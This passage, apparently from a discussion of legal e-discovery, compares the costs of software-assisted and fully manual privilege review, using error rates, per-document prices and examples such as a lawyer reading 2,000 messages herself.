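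Oard and colleagues accept that fully manual review for privilege is sometimes the rational choice. For example, at the error rates from the KPMG test, software reviewing 100,000 documents, 2.7% of them privileged, would clear about 49,600, including 270 privileged ones (0.54%). If a manual check costs $5 per document and corrects 80% of mistakes, checking every cleared document due to go to the other side would be worthwhile if disclosing a privileged one cost more than about $1,150. The lawyers could reduce the bill by skipping groups of documents with a much lower risk, such as those that no lawyer wrote, received or discussed. A court order letting the company recover privileged documents would reduce the loss from a disclosure.

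Reading everything also makes sense in small cases. At 80 cents each, 3,000 documents cost $2,400 to read, which may be less than a senior lawyer would charge to write a prompt, test it and judge a validation sample.

These arguments are weaker for first-level review of a large set. A contract reviewer with a minute for each document is unlikely to follow up an odd nickname, and what she learns is usually lost to the team when her contract ends. The arguments are much stronger for a lawyer who has interviewed the witnesses and will stay on the case. If the sales manager and his boss sent 2,000 messages in the weeks around the call, the lawyer could read them all, regardless of the software's scores, for $10,000 at $5 each, and she would know what had happened ten minutes before "sure — let's do it!" when she reached that message.
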